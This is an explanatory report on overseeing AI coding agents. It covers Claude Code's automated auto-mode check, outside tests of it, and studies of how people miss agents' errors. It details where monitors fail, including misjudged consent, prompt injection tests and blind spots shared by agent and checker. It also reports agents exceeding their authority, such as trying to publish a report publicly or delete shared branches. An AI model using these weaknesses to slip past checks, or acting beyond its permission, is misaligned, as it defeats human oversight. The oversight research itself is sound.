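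On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated review, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode has since become the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Anthropic says sessions still start in manual mode for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The earlier figures on how experienced users loosen oversight predate the switch to auto mode as the default.

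### What auto mode reviews and blocks

In auto mode, most actions never reach a person, and many don't reach the automated check either.

| Action | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Matches a prohibition set by the user or organisation | Claude Code blocks it |
| Matches a rule that requires asking | A person decides |
| Reads a file, or edits one in the project folder | Goes ahead without review, with some exceptions |
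| Runs other commands, uses the network or changes things outside the project | The automated check usually decides |
| Sends secrets or confidential data to an outside destination | The check should block it even if the user asks for it |

Users can also approve narrow commands in advance, such as running a particular test. Auto mode suspends approval rules broad enough to let the agent run almost any code, because the riskiest commands would otherwise bypass the check.

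The check is a second AI model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent if it looks suspicious. The check begins with a quick filter that leans towards blocking but clears most actions, and the model reasons at length only about those the filter flags.

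By default, the check blocks actions such as mass-deleting files in cloud storage, changing systems that customers are using, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The user can authorise many of these, but only by asking for the specific action. In Anthropic's example, the agent may force-push (overwrite a project's shared history) if the user asks it to force-push a particular branch, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo".

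Sending confidential data to an outside destination is one of the actions the check should never approve. To do it, the user would have to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code starts asking the user again and resumes auto mode once the user approves an action. If the check produces no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. These precautions are sensible, but a user who returns after twenty blocks may have paid no attention for hours, and Mitchell and colleagues worry about this kind of handover.

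The medical practice could not copy this design unchanged. Auto mode lets the agent edit project files without review because programmers keep earlier versions and can inspect the changes later. The practice would have to require review of dose changes, because restoring the old record does not undo the harm to a patient.

### Anthropic's data on harmful sessions

Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of the harm, where 0 meant a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly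 the user had asked for the action.

Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic reports that auto mode also did better at every other severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. For example, each mode could have had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged all the harmful sessions, and flagged 1,000 sessions in total in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented no harm. There is no evidence that this happened, but Anthropic's article does not give the numbers needed to rule it out.

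Most users in these months had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the risks of their work. Users with manual approval did not necessarily review each action, because so many had approved broad classes of commands in advance. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how people use manual approval than of what a careful reviewer could achieve. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did.

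Anthropic reports that in an early test, the check missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample contained no errors that everyone had overlooked. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

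The quick filter alone missed only 6.6% of the unauthorised actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. The slower second stage cleared most of the needless blocks but also let more of the unauthorised actions through. For an agent that takes 300 actions a day, the filter alone would hold up about 25 ordinary actions, compared with about one for both stages together. An organisation that had enough staff to review 25 actions a day might prefer to send everything the filter flags to a person, at least for actions where an error would be most severe.

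Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The company recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a running service depends on.

### Independent tests

Outside researchers have found more weaknesses than Anthropic's own comparison suggests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April, before it became the default. The 128 tasks made the user's aim clear but not how far the agent was allowed to go, such as how much it could delete. Of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation, 81.0% went ahead.

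Part of the reason was that 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the check does not review. Even among the actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues chose tasks in which the limits of the user's permission were unclear, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. They do show that the check performs badly when it has to infer what the user would have allowed. Anthropic found the same weakness in its own test. In most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented.

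Wu and colleagues tested auto mode in October on 682 coding tasks in which doing what the user asked could cause harm. The agent caused harm in 14.8% of them with auto mode and in 19.7% with no approval. Both the agent and the check ran on models from other companies, so the study tests the design of auto mode rather than the product Anthropic's customers use. Still, an improvement of about five percentage points is modest for a check meant to replace human approval.

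Anthropic also paid for or arranged some outside tests. The safety company Apollo Research tried to get synthetic attacks past the check, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hostile text in web pages and other material could hijack the agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode or any other added safeguard. The test therefore shows mainly that the models themselves resisted these attacks, and it could hardly have shown how much the check added.

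In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation that it stops such attacks. He would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach.

### Blind spots that the agent and the check share

A second reviewer helps only with errors that the first one misses, and an automated check may miss the same errors as the agent. One reason is that neither has the necessary information. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a command looked harmless but the code it ran would damage the user's files. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command, so a reviewer that reads only those cannot tell the two apart. Auto mode blocked few commands in either group, and the agent caused harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks.

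When Wu and colleagues gave an AI reviewer the whole conversation, harm fell to 17.6%, but the stricter reviewer also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. They then ran each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and gave the same reviewer a short report of what the command had changed. Harm fell to 7.8%, and the reviewer blocked only 1.0% of the twins.

This method works less well for actions that have effects outside the computer. The practice could rehearse a change to its appointment book on a copy, but rehearsing a payment would not reveal that the account belongs to a fraudster. To detect that, the check would need information that did not come from the agent, such as a bank account number that the supplier had confirmed by phone. An office manager who saw only the agent's payment request would lack that information too.

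The agent and the check can also tend to make the same errors. In Claude Code, both are Claude models by default, so they may misinterpret a vague instruction in the same way. Hiding the agent's explanations from the check keeps them from influencing its verdict but doesn't correct a shared misinterpretation. A model from another company might help, though it could have learned the same tendencies from similar training data.

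Organisations often can't tell from public information how independent a check is. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources about agents. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37, but only 4 made clear how independent the validation of its work was. Some of the systems may have had independent validation that the sources did not describe. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the same system may act, judge whether its action was right and write the explanation that people rely on.

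These blind spots matter most when people see only the exceptions. Let d_c be the share of wrong actions that the check flags, and d_h the share of those that a person then stops. The detection rate of the whole arrangement is

d = d_c·d_h,

which can never be higher than d_c, because the errors that the check misses don't reach anyone. If a person also reviews the actions that the check approves, and catches a share m of the errors it missed, the detection rate becomes

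d = d_c·d_h + (1−d_c)·m.

The practice needs a detection rate of at least 50% for payments and 95% for dose changes. If its check caught 83% of errors, as Anthropic's did in the test with 52 actions, and nobody overruled a correct block, the check would be good enough for payments. But it would leave an expected loss of £170 per dose change, more than three times what the partners tolerate. If a doctor also reviewed every approved change and caught 80% of the remaining errors, the loss would fall to £34. If the doctor and the check tended to miss the same errors, and the doctor caught only half of what remained, the loss would be £85, which is still too much.

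These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how well such a check catches wrong doses. But they show why adding a person to an automated check helps more if that person has information the check lacks. A doctor who knows the patient can notice an error that rereading the agent's request would not reveal.

### Where the two positions agree and differ

Both sides reject having a person approve a long series of mostly harmless actions, and both want some limits that don't depend on anyone's attention. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks as a supplement to human review, for properties that don't require judgment, and Anthropic wants people to review high-stakes production changes. In the medical practice, both would probably let a program check the filing and a doctor check the doses. Automating the doctor's review would save little because there are only four dose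 changes a day.

Anthropic largely accepts that supervisors will be inattentive and moves routine decisions to a program, whereas Mitchell and colleagues attribute the inattention to bad design and want to improve the supervisor's job. They would probably also disagree about which decisions are routine. Many times a day, auto mode decides whether a user has consented to an action, which is a matter of judgment and is where the check most often goes wrong.

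An automated check that works well also leaves supervisors with fewer cases to review, so over time they have less practice to draw on when a difficult one arrives. An organisation can compensate by having them regularly do the work without the agent, but this costs money, and the expense will be harder to justify the better the check performs.

The existing evidence can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic compared auto mode with ordinary approval prompts, which Mitchell and colleagues also consider inadequate. A fairer test would compare auto mode with supervisors who see fewer cases, have enough time for each and regularly do the work themselves. The test would also need to last long enough for any loss of skill to appear, which may have taken only three months in the Polish colonoscopy centres.

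## How well people catch an agent's errors

To keep the expected loss within the partners' limit, the practice's office manager has to catch at least half of the wrong payments, and a doctor has to catch 95% of the wrong dose changes. Researchers who measured how often people stop an agent's mistakes under ordinary conditions usually found rates below 50%.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

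Anthropic published the largest of these tests in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

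Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Attention may have faded over the session, or the testers who clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

These testers would have added little to the automated check. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. If every command had needed approval from both auto mode and a tester, the share of commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

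The artificial setting probably lowered the testers' score. The code wasn't theirs, they faced no consequences for mistakes, and people in a paid study can reasonably assume that the researchers won't let them do any damage. Knowing they were being evaluated may have raised the score. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for a developer guarding a company's live database, and an even worse estimate for a doctor.

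Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which appeared in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. Automated checks are better suited to clearly dangerous commands than to the unclear permissions that Ji and colleagues tested. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. However, auto mode blocked few actions needlessly in an earlier test, which suggests that it did not outperform people by blocking indiscriminately.

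These objections weaken the comparison with auto mode more than they weaken the finding that most testers approved an obviously dangerous command. If the office manager did no better than the testers, £86 of expected loss would remain per payment, well above the £50 limit. The £10 review would still narrowly pay for itself at a detection rate of 13.6%, but not at 5%.

### Why users reject more plans than prompts

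Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. This is plausible, because a plan describes what the agent intends to do, while a prompt may show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

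A plan also gives the user more to object to than a single step does. Suppose a user objects to any given step 3% of the time and rejects a plan if they object to even one step. If the objections are independent, the user will reject about 39% of sixteen-step plans (1 − 0.97^16) without paying any more attention to each step. People also reject sound plans because they have changed their minds. The rejection rates for plans and single steps therefore don't measure how many errors people catch.

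### Hidden defects in code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave people much more opportunity to find mistakes. Each of 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, and could read the code, run it on their own examples, edit it and question the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two others, and contained a defect that the tests did not detect in the remaining two. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functionality.

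Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects that had a usable result. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 they failed to fix, so an organisation couldn't find the bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they were. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better guide, averaging 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed.

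The results varied greatly by task.

| Task | Hidden defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 |
| Build class attendance lists | Drops people who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 |
| Report the status of gym machines | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Ignores a person's earlier request if it appears later in the data | 5 of 11 |
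| Merge duplicate tags | Treats upper and lower case as different | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

One simple example exposes the billing defect, because a charge followed by an equal refund should leave a balance of zero. To find the defect in the class schedule, someone has to think to test two classes that meet at exactly the same minute. Yet average confidence was above 4 out of 5 for both tasks. A medical practice would likewise need to measure how often its doctors catch each kind of mistake, since a doctor who always spots a tenfold overdose may still miss a dangerous combination of drugs.

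Participants with more programming skill also fixed more of the hidden defects. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that a supervisor has to know the work itself, and that experience with agents can't make up for gaps in that knowledge.

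In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond running the required tests, but in 23 of these they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they misread it. In another four they noticed the defect but failed to fix it. A supervisor who only had to reject the work could have stopped those four as well, which would raise the detection rate to 45%.

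Visible failures may make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 (9%), among six people, when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. Overall, participants did about equally well on hidden defects before and after a visible failure, so any extra alertness probably didn't last.

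These were short exercises with planted defects, and the agent's first version was wrong in two tasks out of three. Engineers responsible for a real product may check more carefully, but they also have far more code to read and fewer errors to keep them suspicious.

### What developers do before, during and after a run

In *Looks Fine to Me*, the review began after the agent had finished. Developers in ordinary jobs do part of the review earlier. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the users worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

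Before running the agent, the developers wrote standing instructions for it and sometimes listed things it must never delete. Many then agreed on a plan with it and split the work into small pieces that they could test separately. These steps can prevent errors that the developers might not notice later, but it is hard to know how much detail an agent needs. Developers may have to write out requirements that seem obvious to them, such as security.

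The developers rarely watched the agent during a run. Those who did mostly skimmed its account of its work or took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. One developer found that correcting the agent midway didn't fix the problem, and preferred to stop it and start again with a new prompt.

Most of the effort came after the agent had written the code, and how much was needed depended on what was at stake. One developer read every line of code that other people's systems would rely on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was slow because the developers had not written the code themselves. They also had to start again after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else.

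To save time, the developers treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. Relying on tests would have missed every hidden defect in *Looks Fine to Me*, because all of them passed the supplied tests. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects leads people to check least where they are least able to recognise a mistake. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement doesn't help if both make the same error.

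The interviews show how developers think they work but don't measure how many errors they miss. Dhanorkar and colleagues also suggest that developers skipped live monitoring because they gave agents small, quick tasks. Agents now often complete jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. A developer who checks such a job only after it is finished has much more to review and may be too late to stop an irreversible step.

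### Why people miss errors

People miss an agent's errors partly because the errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that people who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. Radiologists and airport security officers show the same pattern.

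In the practice, where 0.2% of dose changes are wrong and the agent makes four a day, a doctor would see a wrong one about twice a year. A more accurate agent could therefore lead its supervisor to miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, and this raises the doctor's miss rate from 10% to 30%. The share of dose changes that are wrong and get through falls from 0.2% to 0.06%. Patients are safer, but uncaught errors fall by a factor of about three, instead of ten if the doctor's miss rate had stayed the same. The size of the effect could differ from that in image searches, because reading a patient's notes is a different task.

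Habit and tiredness add to the problem. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models attention as a limited supply that each request for approval reduces. The paper did not study people, but its model fits the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that repeated approval by software practitioners may reflect habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that two agent developers, Anthropic and Perplexity, call approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

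Automation bias can make people miss even common errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The ten correct suggestions at the start apparently led many of the radiologists to doubt their own reading.

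Knowing that a task is dangerous doesn't reliably protect people. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that only 8.6% of people shown a plain warning noticed anything wrong with a compromised agent. The rate was 7.3% in the medical task, which participants rated as the most severe.

Even an attentive supervisor may not have the evidence that would reveal an error. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices, then asks for permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the permission request shows that sending the file breaks the user's restriction.

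In one study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 32.5% when they could also see the exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps. Half the requests were unsafe in both conditions, so the difference was not due to how rare unsafe requests were, but to many people approving them because they could not see what was wrong.

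### Whether better design helps

People who favour close human oversight can argue that most of these supervisors had a badly designed job, and the experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports them. When the screen also connected the relevant steps in a single statement, people approved only 24.2% of the unsafe requests. The benefit of adding that statement is uncertain, because each version had only 20 participants and the result is compatible with no effect. The improvement over the ordinary prompt is much larger, but the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people approved 86% of the legitimate requests instead of 92%.

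A supervisor who refused 76% of wrong actions would be good enough for the practice's payments but not for its dose changes. Better displays don't always raise accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a new display made people faster and more confident but no more accurate.

Another proposal is to ask people for approval less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. They all faced the same 18 actions, and seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to allow each action, and a second decided only on the ten that an AI model had selected. A third group wrote rules in advance but still decided on 10.9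 actions on average, because most of their rules told the assistant to ask.

The first group approved 40% of the excessive actions it saw, compared with 46% in the second group and 67% in the third. If fewer prompts made people more careful, the first group should have approved the largest share. The third group is hard to compare with the others, because Yan did not assign all its members at random and they saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them. The first group also took less than two and a half minutes on average to decide on all 18 actions, which is hardly long enough to tire anyone. The results suggest that fewer prompts alone don't make people careful, but they can't rule out a benefit over a full working day.

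Supervisors could also review several steps at once. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested this with 48 people, who oversaw an agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. People finished 13.5% faster with planned checkpoints than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the checkpoints. Most of the time saved came from catching errors early in a task, before the agent could build on them. But the reported results cover time and preference, not how many errors people caught. The study also compared checkpoints with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show that a few large reviews work better than approving every action.

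Airports already use something similar to the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Many countries require baggage scanners to insert images of fictitious weapons, mainly to train and monitor staff. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also improve detection of real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 real displays, one in ten of which contained a T. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added displays with planted Ts and told them afterwards where each planted T had been. False alarms did not rise significantly.

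Further experiments suggested that planted targets help because people expect targets more often, and that they mostly help people find targets similar to the planted ones. Planting tenfold overdoses might therefore do little to help a doctor notice a dangerous drug combination. The evidence from other tasks is also less favourable. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tested seven changes. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they increased false alarms.

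The practice could plant one error for every nine real dose changes, which would raise the share of wrong changes under review from 0.2% to about 10%. At £20 per review, this would add about £2.20 to the cost of reviewing each real change. The practice would need a varied set of errors and a reliable way to stop planted doses from reaching patients.

Feedback may help or hurt people's ability to catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions did. Dissanayake and colleagues did not set out to test feedback, so some of this improvement may be due to practice. Caruso and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which feedback after every case made people miss more rare targets, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Showing a doctor the errors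 they missed may work better than confirming hundreds of correct approvals.

Protecting time for review plausibly helps people catch errors, but that is harder to establish from these studies. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. However, some of the extra time went into fixing the defect, and the researchers did not vary how long people had. Becker and colleagues report that making people wait before they answered in image searches did not stop them from missing rare targets. A doctor needs several minutes to read a patient's notes, but that time won't help if the notes lack the information that shows the dose is wrong, or if the doctor doesn't know what to look for.

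## Whether severity can be judged before the agent acts

Supervisors who can properly examine only some of an agent's actions have to choose which ones before anyone knows how they will turn out. The expected-loss tests assume that the medical practice can estimate the loss from an error in advance. The partners might manage this for four kinds of task. But an agent with hundreds of tools takes actions that nobody thought of beforehand, so their severity ratings have to come from a fixed list, a program or another AI model.

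### Methods of rating an action

The simplest method gives each type of tool a fixed weight. *Recursive Governance* (2026) assigns 0.5 to a tool that reads internal data, 1 to one that reads external data, 2.5 to one that makes reversible changes and 5 to one that makes irreversible changes, such as bank transfers. This is quick and predictable, but a transfer of £5 gets the same weight as one of £5 million.

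*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) rates an action's effects instead. The rating depends on whether someone can restore the previous state, whether the effects reach anyone besides the user, and whether the action gives somebody lasting access. *AURA-Eval* (2026) also considers how vulnerable the target is and how many people or systems depend on it. By its criteria, erasing temporary files rates high on permanence but affects nothing sensitive. Ratings like these are more informative than a weight per tool, but whoever makes them has to know the circumstances.

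Raters often disagree about whether an action can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* compared its reversibility classes for 481 tools with classes based on the tools' existing labels. The two differed for 118 tools, and for 61 of those the difference determined whether the agent would need approval. One of the paper's two authors also rated 148 tools, mostly by accepting an AI model's suggestions in batches. Of these ratings, 75 matched the paper's classes and 67 were stricter. Some of the disagreement was about which effects to count, such as whether a change becomes irreversible if it triggers a notification to someone outside, so the comparison doesn't show which ratings were right.

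An AI model can also give different verdicts on the same case. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe an automated check in the coding tool Cursor. They ran the same cases through it repeatedly, and when it sometimes allowed an action and sometimes blocked it, they usually concluded that its instructions were unclear and tightened them.

### Anthropic's ratings of 998,481 tool calls

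In February 2026, Anthropic published ratings of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent. The calls came from customers who had built agents on the company's models. Claude scored the risk of each call from 1, where an error would have no consequences, to 10, where it could cause substantial harm. It judged 0.8% of the calls irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and found some form of human involvement in 73%.

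These results suggest that a supervisor could concentrate on a small part of an agent's work. If 0.8% of the practice's 300 daily actions were irreversible, the supervisor would have two or three to check each day. But irreversible actions are not always severe. Sending an email is irreversible, for example, but usually does no harm. The count could also leave out harmful dose changes, because the record is easy to correct. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, and programmers usually keep earlier versions of their work, so irreversible actions may be more common in other fields.

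Anthropic published the risk scores as averages for groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. Such averages can hide the riskiest actions, since nine actions that score 1 and one that scores 10 average only 1.9. Anthropic treats the scores as comparisons, not precise measurements. An action that scores 6 is not necessarily twice as harmful as one that scores 3, so the practice couldn't use them as losses in its calculations.

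People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Complexity is different from severity, so the figures don't show that people pay least attention to the most severe actions. A one-line change to a live payment system can do more damage than a faulty compiler that nobody uses yet.

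The main weakness is that a model, Claude, rated the actions. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff couldn't inspect the customers' data. When they checked Claude's judgments on other data, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure for human involvement is an upper limit. Claude also couldn't reliably tell real actions from simulated ones, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

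Claude also scored each call separately. It could read the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point, but Anthropic had no reliable way to link calls into sessions. A harmless-looking search would therefore get a low score even if the agent later used the result to delete the wrong file.

### Why the same command can be harmless or severe

An action's severity can depend more on its target than on the command. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a software project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A severity rating based on the word "delete" would be the same in both cases.

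An automated check can avoid some of these mistakes by examining the target first. Cursor's check, for instance, can open a script before deciding whether to let the agent run it. Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but they don't report how many dangerous actions it misses.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on circumstances that are easy to overlook. *Can You Undo It?* tested what happens to unsaved text when an agent closes a browser tab. Reopening the tab restored text in a simple form in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. A single reversibility rating for "close tab" would therefore be wrong for some of these cases.

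An action can also become harder to undo after the agent has taken it. In another of the paper's experiments, someone changed a different paragraph of a file after the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased that person's work every time. A program that merged the two versions preserved it, but when both edits affected the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In the practice, a nurse might record an allergy an hour after the agent edits a patient's notes. Restoring the earlier version would delete the allergy, and no rating made before the agent's edit could have taken that entry into account.

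### How harmless steps add up

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, describe an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent reads customers' emails, saves them to a working file and sends a summary that still contains the customers' personal details through an outside email service. Each step looks normal, but together they leak private data.

Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent 357 times on 40 simulated tasks and used 72 of the runs to test ways of detecting such violations. An AI model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. A monitor that tracked the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible caught 94.7% of the violations and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs.

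This comparison favours the monitor, because most violations were defined by rules much like its own. The rules also didn't cover the content of messages, so a summary with all personal details removed could still count as a leak. The experiment therefore shows that remembering earlier steps helps a monitor detect dangerous combinations of tools and data, but not how many real leaks it would catch.

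### How a small early error spreads

A mistake in a minor step can have severe consequences in a later one. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent searched the list of jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. Searching the list was harmless, but a wrong match could have led the agent to destroy a colleague's work.

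Suppose two patients have the same name and the practice's agent files a blood test under the wrong one. A week later the agent uses the result to propose a new dose. The doctor who reviews the proposal finds a blood test that supports it and approves the change. The severe error is hard to recognise by then, though anyone who compared the dates of birth would have noticed the original mistake.

The practice's estimate of £5 per misfiled letter leaves out this danger. If one misfiled letter in 1,000 led to a wrong dose, with an average loss of £500,000, the expected loss per misfiled letter would rise by £500. With 2% of letters misfiled, the expected loss per letter handled would rise from 10p to £10.10. A 50p check could not be worthwhile when the expected loss was 10p, but it would now pay for itself if it caught more than one error in twenty. The same reasoning applies to a whole workload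 in the model of spreading errors, but here the partners would have to know which letters lead to doses.

### Whether to rate plans or whole tasks

Rating a plan or a whole task could help when steps look harmless separately but may be harmful together. For example, a supervisor who reads that the agent will collect customers' emails and send a summary outside the company can ask beforehand whether the summary will include personal details.

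Dhodapkar and Pishori's data give some support to rating tasks. All 100 runs of research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 runs of data-handling tasks. Only 6 of the 157 runs of technical tasks did. A rule that flagged every task in the first two groups before the agent began would have caught 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs. The step-by-step monitor did about as well, although its results come only from the 72 test runs. Tasks in real offices are unlikely to divide so neatly, since people safely send confidential summaries every day.

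*Revisable by Design* (2026) gives each task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1, which it treats as a fixed property of the task that depends on the agent's tools and is known before the work begins. The experiments with browser tabs and file edits make that doubtful. A single number can also hide one irreversible step among many reversible ones.

The first sign of danger may appear only after the agent has started. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes 1,139 simulated runs in which a danger develops gradually. In one example, an agent learns while working that the files it is handling are marked as critical, then tries to delete them without confirmation. A plan to tidy up the files would not have mentioned the marking.

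Sun and colleagues asked 16 AI models to stop an agent after the first warning sign but before irreversible harm. The best model, GPT-4o, did this and identified the type of danger in 40.74% of runs. On average, the models stopped the agent too early in 46.6% of runs and too late in only 0.44%. AI models wrote the runs. The newest models tested are well behind today's, so current ones may do better. The results still suggest that a monitor can look safe simply because it interrupts before it has any evidence of danger.

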